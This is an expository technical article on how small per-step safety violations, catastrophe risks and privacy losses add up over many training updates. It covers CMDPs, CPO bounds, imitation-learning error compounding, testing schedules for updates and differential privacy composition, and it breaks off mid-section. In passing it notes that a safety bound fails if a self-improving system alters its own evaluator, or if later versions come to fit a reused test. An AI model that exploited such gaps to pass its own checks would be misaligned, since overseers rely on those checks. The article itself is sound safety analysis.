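# Do bounded per-step safety violations accumulate into unbounded harm over training?

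## The question and the three ways harm can add up

Training adjusts a model's parameters thousands of times, and after release the developer may keep replacing the model with newer versions. Researchers prove many safety guarantees for only one step at a time. Such a guarantee caps how far the step can exceed the safety limit, or how likely it is to go wrong. Even if every step meets its guarantee, whether thousands of them are safe together depends on how quickly the permitted errors shrink from step to step, and on what counts as harm.

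Suppose a chatbot starts out giving practically no harmful answers, and its developer updates it 10,000 times under a rule that no update may raise the share of harmful answers by more than 0.01 percentage points. An increase of that size would add, on average, 0.1 harmful answers to a test of 1,000 questions, so nobody would notice it. Yet 10,000 such increases add up to 100 percentage points, so the developer could follow the rule and end with a chatbot that answers harmfully every time. This outcome isn't inevitable, since real updates would presumably lower the rate as well as raise it, but the rule allows it.

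Ten thousand is a realistic number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each of which changed the model once. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, 10,000 releases would take a little under six years.

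### Terms

An *update* is one change to a model's parameters or policy (the rule it uses to choose actions), or the replacement of one deployed version with another. A *violation* is the amount by which a step, episode or policy exceeds a stated safety limit, and it is zero when the limit holds. A *per-step guarantee* bounds the violation, or its probability, at a single update, action or episode. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps, decisions or episodes over which we count the harm. The chatbot's developer has a per-step guarantee and a horizon of 10,000.

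*Regret* is how much worse a learner does in total than a stated comparison policy, usually the best possible one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the learner with a mentor whom it can consult and who need not be perfect. Low regret implies safety only if the reward accounts for the harm.

Where reward and safety are separate, the usual model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. A system in some state takes an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. Each action also has a safety cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang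 and He, 2026) uses an equivalent form, in which a safety score must not fall below a threshold. In both forms the limit applies to an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce some very bad runs.

"Accumulated harm" can mean the total damage done along the way, the chance that an irreversible event has happened by now, or the displacement of the current model from the original. A bound on one of these quantities is no substitute for a bound on another. Suppose the share of the chatbot's answers that are harmful rises by the full 0.01 percentage points at every update, and each version answers 1,000 questions before the next one replaces it. After 10,000 updates, the displacement is 100 points, and about five million of the ten million answers have been harmful. If one harmful answer in a million causes an irreversible event, independently of the others, the chance that at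 least one such event has happened is about 99.3%. If the developer had stopped after 5,000 updates, the displacement would be half as large, the total harm a quarter as large, and the chance of an irreversible event about 71%.

### Damage that adds up

If every step may exceed the limit by the same amount ε, the total violation after T steps can reach εT, and it grows as long as training continues. For the total to grow more slowly, the violations must shrink, and its growth depends heavily on how fast they do. The table gives the total for four patterns, each with a first violation of 1.

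| Violation at step t | Total after 100 steps | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 1/√t | 18.6 | 198.5 | 1,998.5 | none |
| 1/t | 5.19 | 9.79 | 14.39 | none |
| 1/t² | 1.635 | 1.645 | 1.645 | π²/6 ≈ 1.645 |

The pattern 1/√t is very common in learning theory. *Regret Analysis* (2025) bounds its total by the area under the curve 1/√τ from 0 to T, which is 2√T. This growth is *sublinear*, meaning slower than T, so the average per step tends to zero. In the table, the average falls from 0.19 to 0.002 while the total rises a hundredfold. Both facts follow from the same theorem, but an abstract that mentions only "vanishing average violation" leaves out the growing total. If the violations are doses of radiation or wrongly refused benefits, the harm to the people affected depends on the total.

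Violations of 1/t are the borderline case. They shrink towards zero, but their total still grows without bound, though only logarithmically. Only the violations in the last row are *summable*, meaning that their infinite sum is finite. In that row, all the steps after step 100 together add about 0.01 to the total.

The total also depends on whether safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. Suppose ten episodes exceed a limit by two points each and the next twenty stay one point below it. With cancellation, the total is zero, and this measure is called *weak* violation. *Strong* violation adds up only the excesses, so the total is twenty. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines both and recommends the strong measure because a learner should not be able to offset large early violations by being very cautious later. Zuo and colleagues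 give a physical reason: excess load on a power grid causes wear that later restraint does not repair, and in automated anaesthesia a few severe breaches may do permanent injury. They keep the strong total nearly constant by choosing safety margins that make the excesses summable.

Violations can also cancel out within an episode. A CMDP limits the expected total harm over an episode, so cautious actions can offset an earlier dangerous one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by setting a limit for each step and adding up only the amounts above it. A claim that total violation is small therefore means little unless we know whether safe steps or episodes were allowed to offset unsafe ones.

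### Events that happen once

Some harms leave no room for a running total. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, as Plaut and colleagues put it, and for such cases they replace the sum by a product. Let p_t be the chance of catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving T steps is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_T).

If every p_t is below 1, this product has a positive limit exactly when the p_t have a finite sum. Since 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), the probability of survival is at most e^(−Σp_t), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the p_t after some step add up to less than one half, so the chance of a catastrophe in those later steps is also below one half. The finitely many factors before them are all positive, so the limit is positive too.

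If the probability of catastrophe is p = 0.00001 at every step, the chance of surviving 100,000 steps is 0.99999 to the power 100,000, or about 0.37, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. If instead the probability at step t is p_t = 0.01/t², the first step is a thousand times more dangerous, but the probability falls below 0.00001 from the 32nd step on. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens, over an unlimited number of steps, is then about 1.6%.

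The rule describes what happens over infinitely many steps, so it is a weak guide to any actual training run. With p_t = 0.01/t, the sum diverges and catastrophe is eventually certain, but its probability reaches one half only after more than 10²⁹ steps. A finite sum can also mean high risk, since hazards that add up to 5 leave a survival chance below 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to approving updates. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI systems that run statistical tests and whose developers keep changing them. If each of G defective versions independently passes the check with probability η, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − η)^G, which is over 99% for η = 5% and G = 100. To limit this risk, the paper sets the permitted error at the r-th update to 6δ/(π²r²), apart from a small reserve, so that the permitted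 errors sum to at most δ. The first update accounts for 61% of this total and the tenth for 0.6%.

Two classical results, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, give conditions under which such events occur finitely or infinitely often. By the first lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur, whether or not they are independent. By the second, if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then infinitely many occur with probability 1. This second conclusion may not hold if the events are dependent. Suppose a model has a 0.00001 probability of carrying a flaw that makes every step fail, and otherwise never fails. Each step has a failure probability of 0.00001, and the sum over all steps is infinite, but the probability of ever seeing a failure is still only 0.00001.

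The 63% figure assumes that the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, if each of 100,000 steps fails with probability 0.00001, the chance of at least one failure can be anywhere from 0.001%, if the steps always fail together, to 100%, if no two ever do. The upper end is given by the *union bound*, which says that the chance of at least one event happening is at most the sum of the separate chances, however the events depend on one another. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound for a system that modifies itself, because each proposal depends on the outcome of earlier ones and assuming independence would be unrealistic.

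In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) requires that the rates at which a safety check wrongly accepts unsafe modifications have a finite sum, and says that this makes the system "almost surely safe". This overstates the result, because "almost surely" means with probability 1 in probability theory. A finite sum gives a positive chance of no failure, as Scrivens says elsewhere in the paper, and probability 1 of only finitely many failures, which may still be too many if the failures are irreversible.

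Accumulated damage can also make a single catastrophic event more likely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which is one abrupt event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a modest shock causes collapse. In the accumulative case, the hazard, or chance of collapse at each step, depends on the damage so far. Suppose the damage never heals and the hazard is proportional to it. Even if new damage shrinks as 1/t², the total damage and the hazard both level off above zero, so the probability of survival goes to zero even though the violations have a finite sum. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, add that order and combination matter. Personal details that a user shares for separate tasks may reveal much more when somebody combines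 them than adding up the separate disclosures would suggest.

### Distance from the original

Displacement measures how far a model ends up from where it started, whatever route it took. A model that does great damage and then returns to its starting point has a displacement of zero. A model can also move a long way inside a sealed training environment and harm nobody until its release. Displacement is therefore the natural quantity to watch during training, when the question is what kind of model one is about to deploy.

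If each update moves a measured property by at most d, then n updates move it by at most nd. The total reaches nd only if every update pushes in the same direction. In the chatbot's case, 10,000 updates of 0.01 points in random directions would typically move the property about one point from where it started, while the same updates in one direction would move it 100 points. The worst case therefore requires a cause that keeps pushing in one direction. Training could contain such a cause, because the same reward shapes every update.

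The total harm also depends on which version each new one is compared with. A rule that no version may be more than 0.01 points worse than the *original* caps the displacement at 0.01, however many updates follow. The chatbot's developer compared each version with the one just before it, so the reference moved with the model. Statisticians who study medical products call the resulting slow decline *bio-creep*. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a real case of a moving reference. During training, a penalty discouraged the model from moving far from a reference model, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest version. After the first 400 steps, the penalty no longer tied the model to its starting point. The penalty was a training technique rather than a safety rule, but a safety rule that updated its reference in this way would also stop tying the model to its starting point.

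How well a measure of distance tracks harm has to be tested empirically. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, here over a model's answers, departs from another. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that the KL divergence from the base model reliably predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities after training on a new task. In a small image-classification network, one curve relating the two fitted both training methods the study compared. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a looser link. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation, and in some cases a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. A cap on KL divergence therefore gives some reassurance about lost abilities, but much less than a cap on the loss itself would.

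### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether a sum converges depends on its tail, which no experiment can observe. Only a theorem can therefore support a claim about an unlimited number of steps, and only under the theorem's assumptions. Wu and colleagues specify that their bound holds for a fixed score and a fixed distribution of test cases, and that it no longer holds if the system can change its own evaluator. Simulations are useful in a different way, because the researcher builds the world and knows which updates were harmful, and so can count every wrong approval and see what happens when an assumption fails.

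Experiments on language models can measure displacement in the systems people actually use, over as many updates as researchers can run, but they are much worse at detecting rare events. If the true failure rate is 0.00001, the same rate that gave a 63% chance of catastrophe over 100,000 steps, a test of 1,000 queries will show no failure 99 times in 100. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate each query's probability of producing a bad answer, even when no bad answer appears, and extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that users will ask the same sorts of questions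 as the testers did.

Records of deployed systems show real harm, including kinds nobody thought to test for, but they seldom isolate the cause. Li and colleagues point out that if someone grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led to the use, or both. Checking individual answers would not settle this, since each might be acceptable by itself. Researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with a suitable comparison group.

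## What a guarantee for one policy update says about a thousand updates

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for training neural networks under a safety limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound on how far a single update can push the expected cost above the limit. This bound is a weak guarantee over a thousand updates. With ordinary settings it exceeds the largest possible cost, and even a much tighter bound would let the total violation grow with every update.

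### One update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) works on a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with discounted costs. A cost t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. If each step can cost at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. J_C(π) is the expected discounted cost of a policy π, and d is the limit on it.

The algorithm has data only from its current policy, π_k, and must judge candidates that it has never run. It estimates the cost of a candidate π with a *surrogate*:

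J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1−γ)

Here A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, the expected extra cost of taking action a in state s and then following π_k, compared with following π_k from s onwards. The average E is over states visited by the old policy and actions chosen by the candidate. A candidate that acts differently will also reach different states, and the surrogate does not include this change.

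The estimate is therefore accurate only for candidates close to π_k, so CPO also limits the KL divergence of the candidate π from π_k. In a single state, this divergence is the sum over actions of π(a|s) · ln(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s)). It is zero if the two policies behave identically and large if π often takes actions that π_k hardly ever took. CPO averages it over the states that π_k visits and requires the average to be at most δ.

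At each update, CPO runs π_k for a batch of episodes and estimates the surrogates for reward and cost. It then picks the candidate with the highest surrogate reward among those with a surrogate cost of at most d and an average divergence of at most δ. For the policy it picks, π_{k+1}, the bound is

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1−γ)²

The only new symbol is ε. Each state has an average cost advantage over the new policy's actions, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average across all states. The second term on the right, the *excess*, bounds the surrogate's error from using the old policy's states.

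With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. No policy's cost can exceed 100, so every policy trivially satisfies the bound. An ε of 0.1 is already small, because an advantage could in principle be close to 100. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit, so a thousand such updates would have a total violation of zero. It adds the worst-case error to the surrogate cost and requires the sum to stay at or below d. Its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1, so they used CPO, a faster approximation.

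CPO does better in simulation than its bound suggests. On simulated robots that had to stay inside a zone or avoid bombs, it kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly on it in the simplest tasks. With a rival method, which adjusts a penalty gradually as violations occur, a four-legged robot's cost jumped when it learned to run, around iteration 350. But Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that CPO missed the limit on tasks where a robot must reach goals or press buttons among obstacles, probably because of approximation errors in the update.

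### What carries over to the next update

Suppose the limit d is 25 and δ is small enough that an update can exceed d by at most 5. The first update may leave the cost at 30. For the second update, CPO measures the cost again and looks for a policy with a surrogate cost of at most 25, so the cost may end at 30 again, but not at 35. The excess does not accumulate because CPO measures it from d at every update.

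The total violation has no such protection. If 1,000 policies all sit at 30 and each runs for one episode, the total is 5,000. If each runs for a batch of 100 episodes, the total is 500,000. In general, K updates can produce K times the excess of one update, and nothing in the theorem makes the excess shrink as training goes on.

The protection against ratcheting holds only if some policy within the permitted divergence has a surrogate cost of at most d. After a bad step there may be no such policy, and CPO then makes a recovery update meant only to lower the cost, regardless of reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that after a similar update in a successor to CPO, the new cost is at most the *previous policy's* cost plus the excess. A run of such updates could in theory raise the cost by one excess each time, although each is meant to lower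 it. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its bound starts from d only if the previous policy was within the limit, and otherwise from that policy's cost.

All this assumes that CPO knows the surrogate cost exactly, but CPO estimates it from a batch. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average over 100 episodes will typically be off by about 2. A smaller δ does not help, because the error in measuring the current policy's cost doesn't depend on the size of the next step. We also can't expect the errors to cancel out over many updates, because CPO picks the most rewarding candidate among those that *look* safe. Where reward and safety conflict, it will tend to pick candidates whose estimated cost is too low. To counter this, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of the chance that the robot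 will soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests the margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors. The bound itself leaves out estimation error, as Tangri and Calliess point out, and their own bound does too.

### How far small steps can lead

By *Pinsker's inequality*, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2), which is about 0.07 for a KL limit of 0.01. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. If the limit holds in every state, one update can therefore change the probability of any action by at most about seven percentage points.

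In the worst case, the total variation distances between successive policies add up, so two updates can change a probability by up to 14 points and fourteen updates by up to 99. After fifteen updates the bound is 106 points, which no longer rules anything out because a probability can't change by more than 100.

Real policies can come fairly close to this. For example, a robot's policy might draw a steering angle from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 can shift the mean by 0.14 standard deviations. After fifteen such shifts in the same direction, the total variation distance from the original policy is 0.71, and the KL divergence is 2.25, which is fifteen squared times 0.01. After 1,000 shifts, the KL divergence would be 10,000. It grows this fast because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence from the first policy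 to the third can exceed the sum of the two steps between them.

Liu and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked how many bad updates their algorithm could recover from. The algorithm searches for a safe policy within a certain radius of the current one, measured in KL divergence. If the policy started out safe and each step is smaller than the radius, the algorithm can always return to a safe policy after one bad update. To guarantee recovery after two, they need steps below an eighth of the radius, and this bound applies to normally distributed actions and small steps. For longer runs of bad updates, the permitted step has to shrink faster than the number of updates grows.

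A KL limit measured from one fixed model does not have this problem. If every version must stay within 0.01 of the original, no action's probability can move more than seven percentage points from its original value, however many updates there are. This protection lasts only while the reference model stays fixed, and DeepSeek's changed. The limit also restricts useful learning as much as harmful drift, and it is weak against rare events. Within a KL divergence of 0.01, a catastrophic action with a probability of one in a million under the original can rise to about one in 640.

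A developer who wants to keep the moving reference could shrink δ over time until the excesses have a finite sum. As long as ε stays the same, this also limits how far the policy can move, because the excess and the permitted movement are both proportional to √δ. If δ at update k is 0.01/k⁴, the excesses add up to about 230 over unlimited training. But the permitted movements then add up to only 0.12 in total variation, so the policy can hardly learn anything.

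The total excess over many updates can stay finite if the KL limit holds in every state. The new policy's actions are then close to the old one's everywhere, so ε shrinks as the steps do, and the excess becomes proportional to δ instead of √δ. If δ falls as 1/k², the excesses have a finite sum, but the movement permitted per update falls only as 1/k, so the policy can still move any distance in total. This argument does not apply to CPO as it stands, because CPO limits only the average divergence. A policy can keep that average low and still change completely in a state it seldom visits, so ε, which depends on the worst state, may not shrink.

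### Why the horizon counts twice

CPO's bound is large mainly because of the factor (1−γ)² in its denominator. With discounting, 1/(1−γ) acts as an effective horizon, the number of steps that count, so the bound grows with the square of that horizon. The same square appears in imitation learning, where the reason is easier to see.

Suppose a learner copies an expert driver from recordings and, in situations the expert encounters, makes a mistake with probability ε at each step (ε now stands for this error rate). If mistakes had no further effect, a drive of T steps would contain εT of them on average. But a mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never went, and the learner, with no examples from there, may go wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t can then lead to about T − t more, and multiplying by ε and summing over t gives roughly εT²/2. Ross and Bagnell analyzed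 this rigorously in 2010, and their bound grows as εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, there would be 0.1 mistakes on average if they were isolated and up to 10 if they compounded. With T = 1,000, the figures are 1 and 1,000, and the second is every step of the drive.

The standard remedy is corrective data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. According to *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019), this reduces the growth from T² to T but takes more of the expert's time. CPO does something similar when it runs its latest policy before each update, which is why the level of its cost does not keep rising.

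Later work shows that how much this remedy helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm that can query the expert, including DAgger, improves on plain copying. Expert advice cannot help, for example, if the first mistake takes the car over a cliff. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) cites a more favorable result, in which μ measures how much damage a single mistake can do if the expert takes over afterwards. DAgger's bound then grows as μT, which is much better than the bound for plain copying when μ is much smaller than T and no better when the two are equal.

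It is less clear how often errors compound in practice. Many experiments have found that DAgger outperforms copying, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that they typically did not separate the effect of the horizon from that of the training loss, and that some of DAgger's advantage may have other causes, such as better internal representations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and proves that errors compound there for policies whose random choices are sufficiently spread out. Quadratic growth is therefore a worst case, but not merely an artefact of a loose proof.

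For language models, the steps are tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Rewards are usually not discounted, so 1/(1−γ) would be infinite, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the length of the answer replaces it. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the classical bound on the surrogate's error for an answer of 4,096 tokens and a KL limit of 0.0001 per token. Under the classical bound, the error in the predicted reward could be as large as 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

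The paper then proves sharper bounds. One grows as T^1.5 and gives 35 in the same example. Another grows as T and, if the divergence over the whole answer is small, gives 8.2, or 4.1 under a further assumption. These are large improvements, but all three figures are still above 1 and therefore uninformative. The T^1.5 bound becomes informative only with a much stricter limit. At one millionth per token, it gives 0.35.

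All these bounds depend on the worst token, and the paper proves that a small total divergence does not limit the divergence at that token. It proposes discarding a whole answer from training if any token in it exceeds the limit. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes a running budget for the divergence along each answer, with tighter limits on early tokens because later tokens depend on them. Researchers have begun to replace per-step limits with cumulative ones, at least within a single answer.

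### Testing every update

A developer can test each update before accepting it, instead of bounding what the update can do. The test of update k has some probability δ_k of passing an update it should have rejected. By the union bound, the chance that this ever happens is at most the sum of the δ_k. With a constant δ_k of 5%, the sum reaches 1 after twenty updates. Sun and colleagues use the schedule δ_k = 6δ/(π²k²), which keeps the sum from exceeding δ, but the smaller error probabilities require more data.

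In the chatbot example, suppose now that no version may answer harmfully more than 0.01% of the time. The developer accepts a version only if n fresh, independent answers contain no harmful one. A version above the limit passes with probability at most e^(−0.0001n), so keeping that probability at or below δ_k requires n = 10,000 × ln(1/δ_k) answers. The table shows the required n for a total risk δ of 5%. Its last column gives the chance that a good version passes, meaning one that answers harmfully 0.001% of the time, a tenth of the limit.

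| Update | Permitted error δ_k | Answers needed | Chance that a good version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 35,000 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 127,000 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.00000003% | 219,000 | 11% |

The amount of data per test grows only with the logarithm of k, so the ten-thousandth test needs about six times as many answers as the first. All 10,000 tests together need about two billion answers. A developer who knew in advance that there would be exactly 10,000 updates could divide the 5% equally and need only 1.2 billion. The rejection rate in the last column may be the more serious problem, since by the end the test rejects nearly nine out of ten good versions. To reject fewer, the developer could allow a few harmful answers per test instead of none, but each test would then need more answers.

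The schedule works only if each test uses fresh answers. If the developer reuses old ones, later versions may fit the test itself, and δ_k no longer describes the test's error. The limit must also stay fixed, or bio-creep could occur even if no test made an error.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the union bound to guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, every policy over K training episodes stays within the safety limit. Their learner builds a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Because the model may be wrong, they add a penalty to every predicted cost, which is larger where the learner has less experience. The penalty depends on K only through the square root of a logarithm. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 5%, covering 1,000 episodes instead of one raises the penalty by 29%.

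The penalty also grows with the number of states, and Ma and colleagues concede that it can make the constraint so strict that no policy satisfies it. Their practical version uses a smaller penalty and raises it whenever the measured cost exceeds the limit. This rule is sensible, but it reacts to violations after they happen, so the guarantee of zero violations no longer applies.

### Violation measured over whole training runs

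Most experiments report how safe a policy is at the end of training but not the harm done during it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measures both. It has eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, including steering round hazards and walking without exceeding a speed limit. Each training run lasts 500 million steps, the cost limit is 25 per episode, and the results are averages over ten runs.

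They measured strong violation for four algorithms on the easiest level by calculating how far the cost exceeded the limit on average over the whole run, as a fraction of the limit. The limit was 25 per episode, so a value of 1 means an average excess of 25 per episode.

The clearest case is a humanoid robot that has to walk below a speed limit. An algorithm called P3O, which raises a penalty when the robot breaks the limit, ended with a cost of 19.3, below the cost limit of 25, so a table of final results would list its policy as safe. But over the whole run, its average excess above the cost limit was more than 25 per episode. If every episode ran its full 2,000 steps, there were 250,000 episodes, and the total excess was more than six million.

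Two other algorithms that also learn a penalty exceeded the limit during training on this task and ended at 12.0 and 14.3. Only FOCOPS, which limits the size of its policy updates much as CPO does, stayed within the limit throughout, but it barely learned to walk, with a final reward of 228 against about 2,400 for those two. Across the eight tasks, P3O learned fastest on average and had the highest cumulative violation on all but one. On two tasks no algorithm broke the limit, but even one that ignored costs ended within it, so those tasks are a weak test of safety.

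These averages don't show whether the excess had stopped by the end of training or would have continued. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that on two of the navigation tasks the robot must first discover which behaviour is unsafe, in which case most of the harm would occur early. The total might then level off in a longer run, but a robot that learned this way outside a simulation would already have done the damage.

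A limit on the average cost still allows some terrible episodes, so Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's bound to a limit on tail risk, under which the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold must be at most, say, 2%. Their algorithm, Canary, enforces this through the mean and variance of the cost, using Cantelli's inequality. By that inequality, the probability that the cost is at least λ above its mean is at most σ²/(σ² + λ²), where σ² is the variance. This holds for any distribution, which matters because the usual assumption of a normal distribution would have understated the risk on one of their tasks by a factor of about two million. The new bound inherits the factor √(2δ)·γ/(1−γ)² from CPO and also contains a term divided by the permitted probability, so a 2% limit multiplies that term by fifty.

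They trained each algorithm 30 times on three simulated tasks with a target of 2%. Over the second half of training, Canary exceeded the threshold in 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of episodes on average, and CPO in 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. Canary's lower violation rates came with lower rewards, 81 against CPO's 203 on the first task. The experiments used no discounting (γ = 1), so the theorem gives no finite bound for them, and Canary's safety in these runs is an empirical result. Even a rate of 0.2% would mean about 2,000 episodes over the threshold in every million.

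## How privacy loss adds up over training steps

Researchers understand how per-step guarantees add up better for privacy loss than for any other harm. A model can memorise its training data, and *differential privacy* limits how much the model reveals about any one record. Each update reveals a little, and theorems bound the total over a training run. This bound keeps growing with the number of updates if outsiders can see every intermediate model, but the loss can level off if they see only the final one.

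### One private update

Take two training sets that are identical except that only one contains Anna's record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[the first training set gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[the second gives a model in S] + δ

and the same holds with the two training sets swapped. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, Anna's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.01. With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and with ε = 100 it is more than 10⁴³, which is no protection at all. The δ is a small allowance for cases in which the factor does not hold.

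The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, adds clipping and noise to ordinary gradient descent. In the version from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), each update starts with a random group of records. For each record, the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that record rises fastest. It then *clips* the gradient, shortening it to a length C if it is longer. It sums the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC, divides by the group size, and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction.

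Clipping caps Anna's influence on the sum at C, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether she influenced it at all. Because the developer chooses both C and σ, they can calculate the privacy loss of an update without having to measure it.

### Ten thousand updates

Suppose every update has ε = 0.01 and δ = 0. By *basic composition*, k updates together have a privacy loss of at most kε, which is 100 for 10,000 updates. Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, notes that this is the best possible bound if δ must stay at zero. *Advanced composition*, a theorem by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010), gives a much smaller total in exchange for a small probability δ′:

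ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With δ′ = 0.000001, the first term is 5.26 and the second 1.01, so 10,000 updates have a total ε of about 6.3.

| Updates | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 |

The total privacy loss is usually far below the worst case because the updates are random, and their losses partly cancel. Suppose each update published a single bit, which is 1 with probability 50.25% if Anna's record is in the data and 49.75% if it is not. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, so a 1 adds 0.01 to the evidence that her record is in the data and a 0 subtracts 0.01. If her record is in the data, the average gain is only 0.00005 per update. After 10,000 updates, the expected total is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The total reaches the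 worst case of 100 only if every bit is a 1, which has a probability of less than one in 10²⁹⁸⁸.

Dwork and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the privacy loss at a step always lies between −ε and ε, its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1), or roughly ε² for small ε. In their formula, the first term allows for the total loss exceeding its average by chance, and the second is the sum of the per-step averages. The steps need not be independent, because the bound on each average holds whatever happened in earlier steps. DP-SGD also draws fresh noise at every update and, unlike CPO, does not favour updates whose random errors make them look safe.

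The square-root growth eventually gives way to linear growth, because the second term is proportional to k and overtakes the first after about 274,000 updates. If each update also has its own δ, these δs add up in full, as error probabilities do under the union bound. At one in a million per update, they reach 1% after 10,000 updates.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) shows exactly how fast privacy can degrade when we know only the ε and δ of each step. A tighter bound has to use more information about the algorithm. For DP-SGD, it can use the fact that an attacker does not know which updates used Anna's record. If each update draws a random 1% of the records, its ε falls to roughly a hundredth. This effect of *subsampling* was already known, but Abadi and colleagues combined it with the *moments accountant*, a better way of adding up the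 losses.

Instead of reducing each update to an ε and a δ, the accountant tracks more of the distribution of its privacy loss. For a range of values λ, it computes

α(λ) = ln E[e^(λ · loss)]

The α(λ) values add up across updates, and the accountant converts their total into a guarantee with δ = min over λ of e^(total α(λ) − λε). If α(λ) is about aλ² for each update, the total after T updates is aTλ², and minimising over λ gives ε = 2√(aT ln(1/δ)). The privacy loss still grows as √T, but with a smaller constant. In an example with 10,000 updates, 1% sampling, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues obtain an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the older composition theorem.

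### When only the final model is visible

These bounds hold even if an attacker sees the model after every update, but many developers release only the final model. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) showed that keeping the intermediate models secret can greatly reduce the privacy loss.

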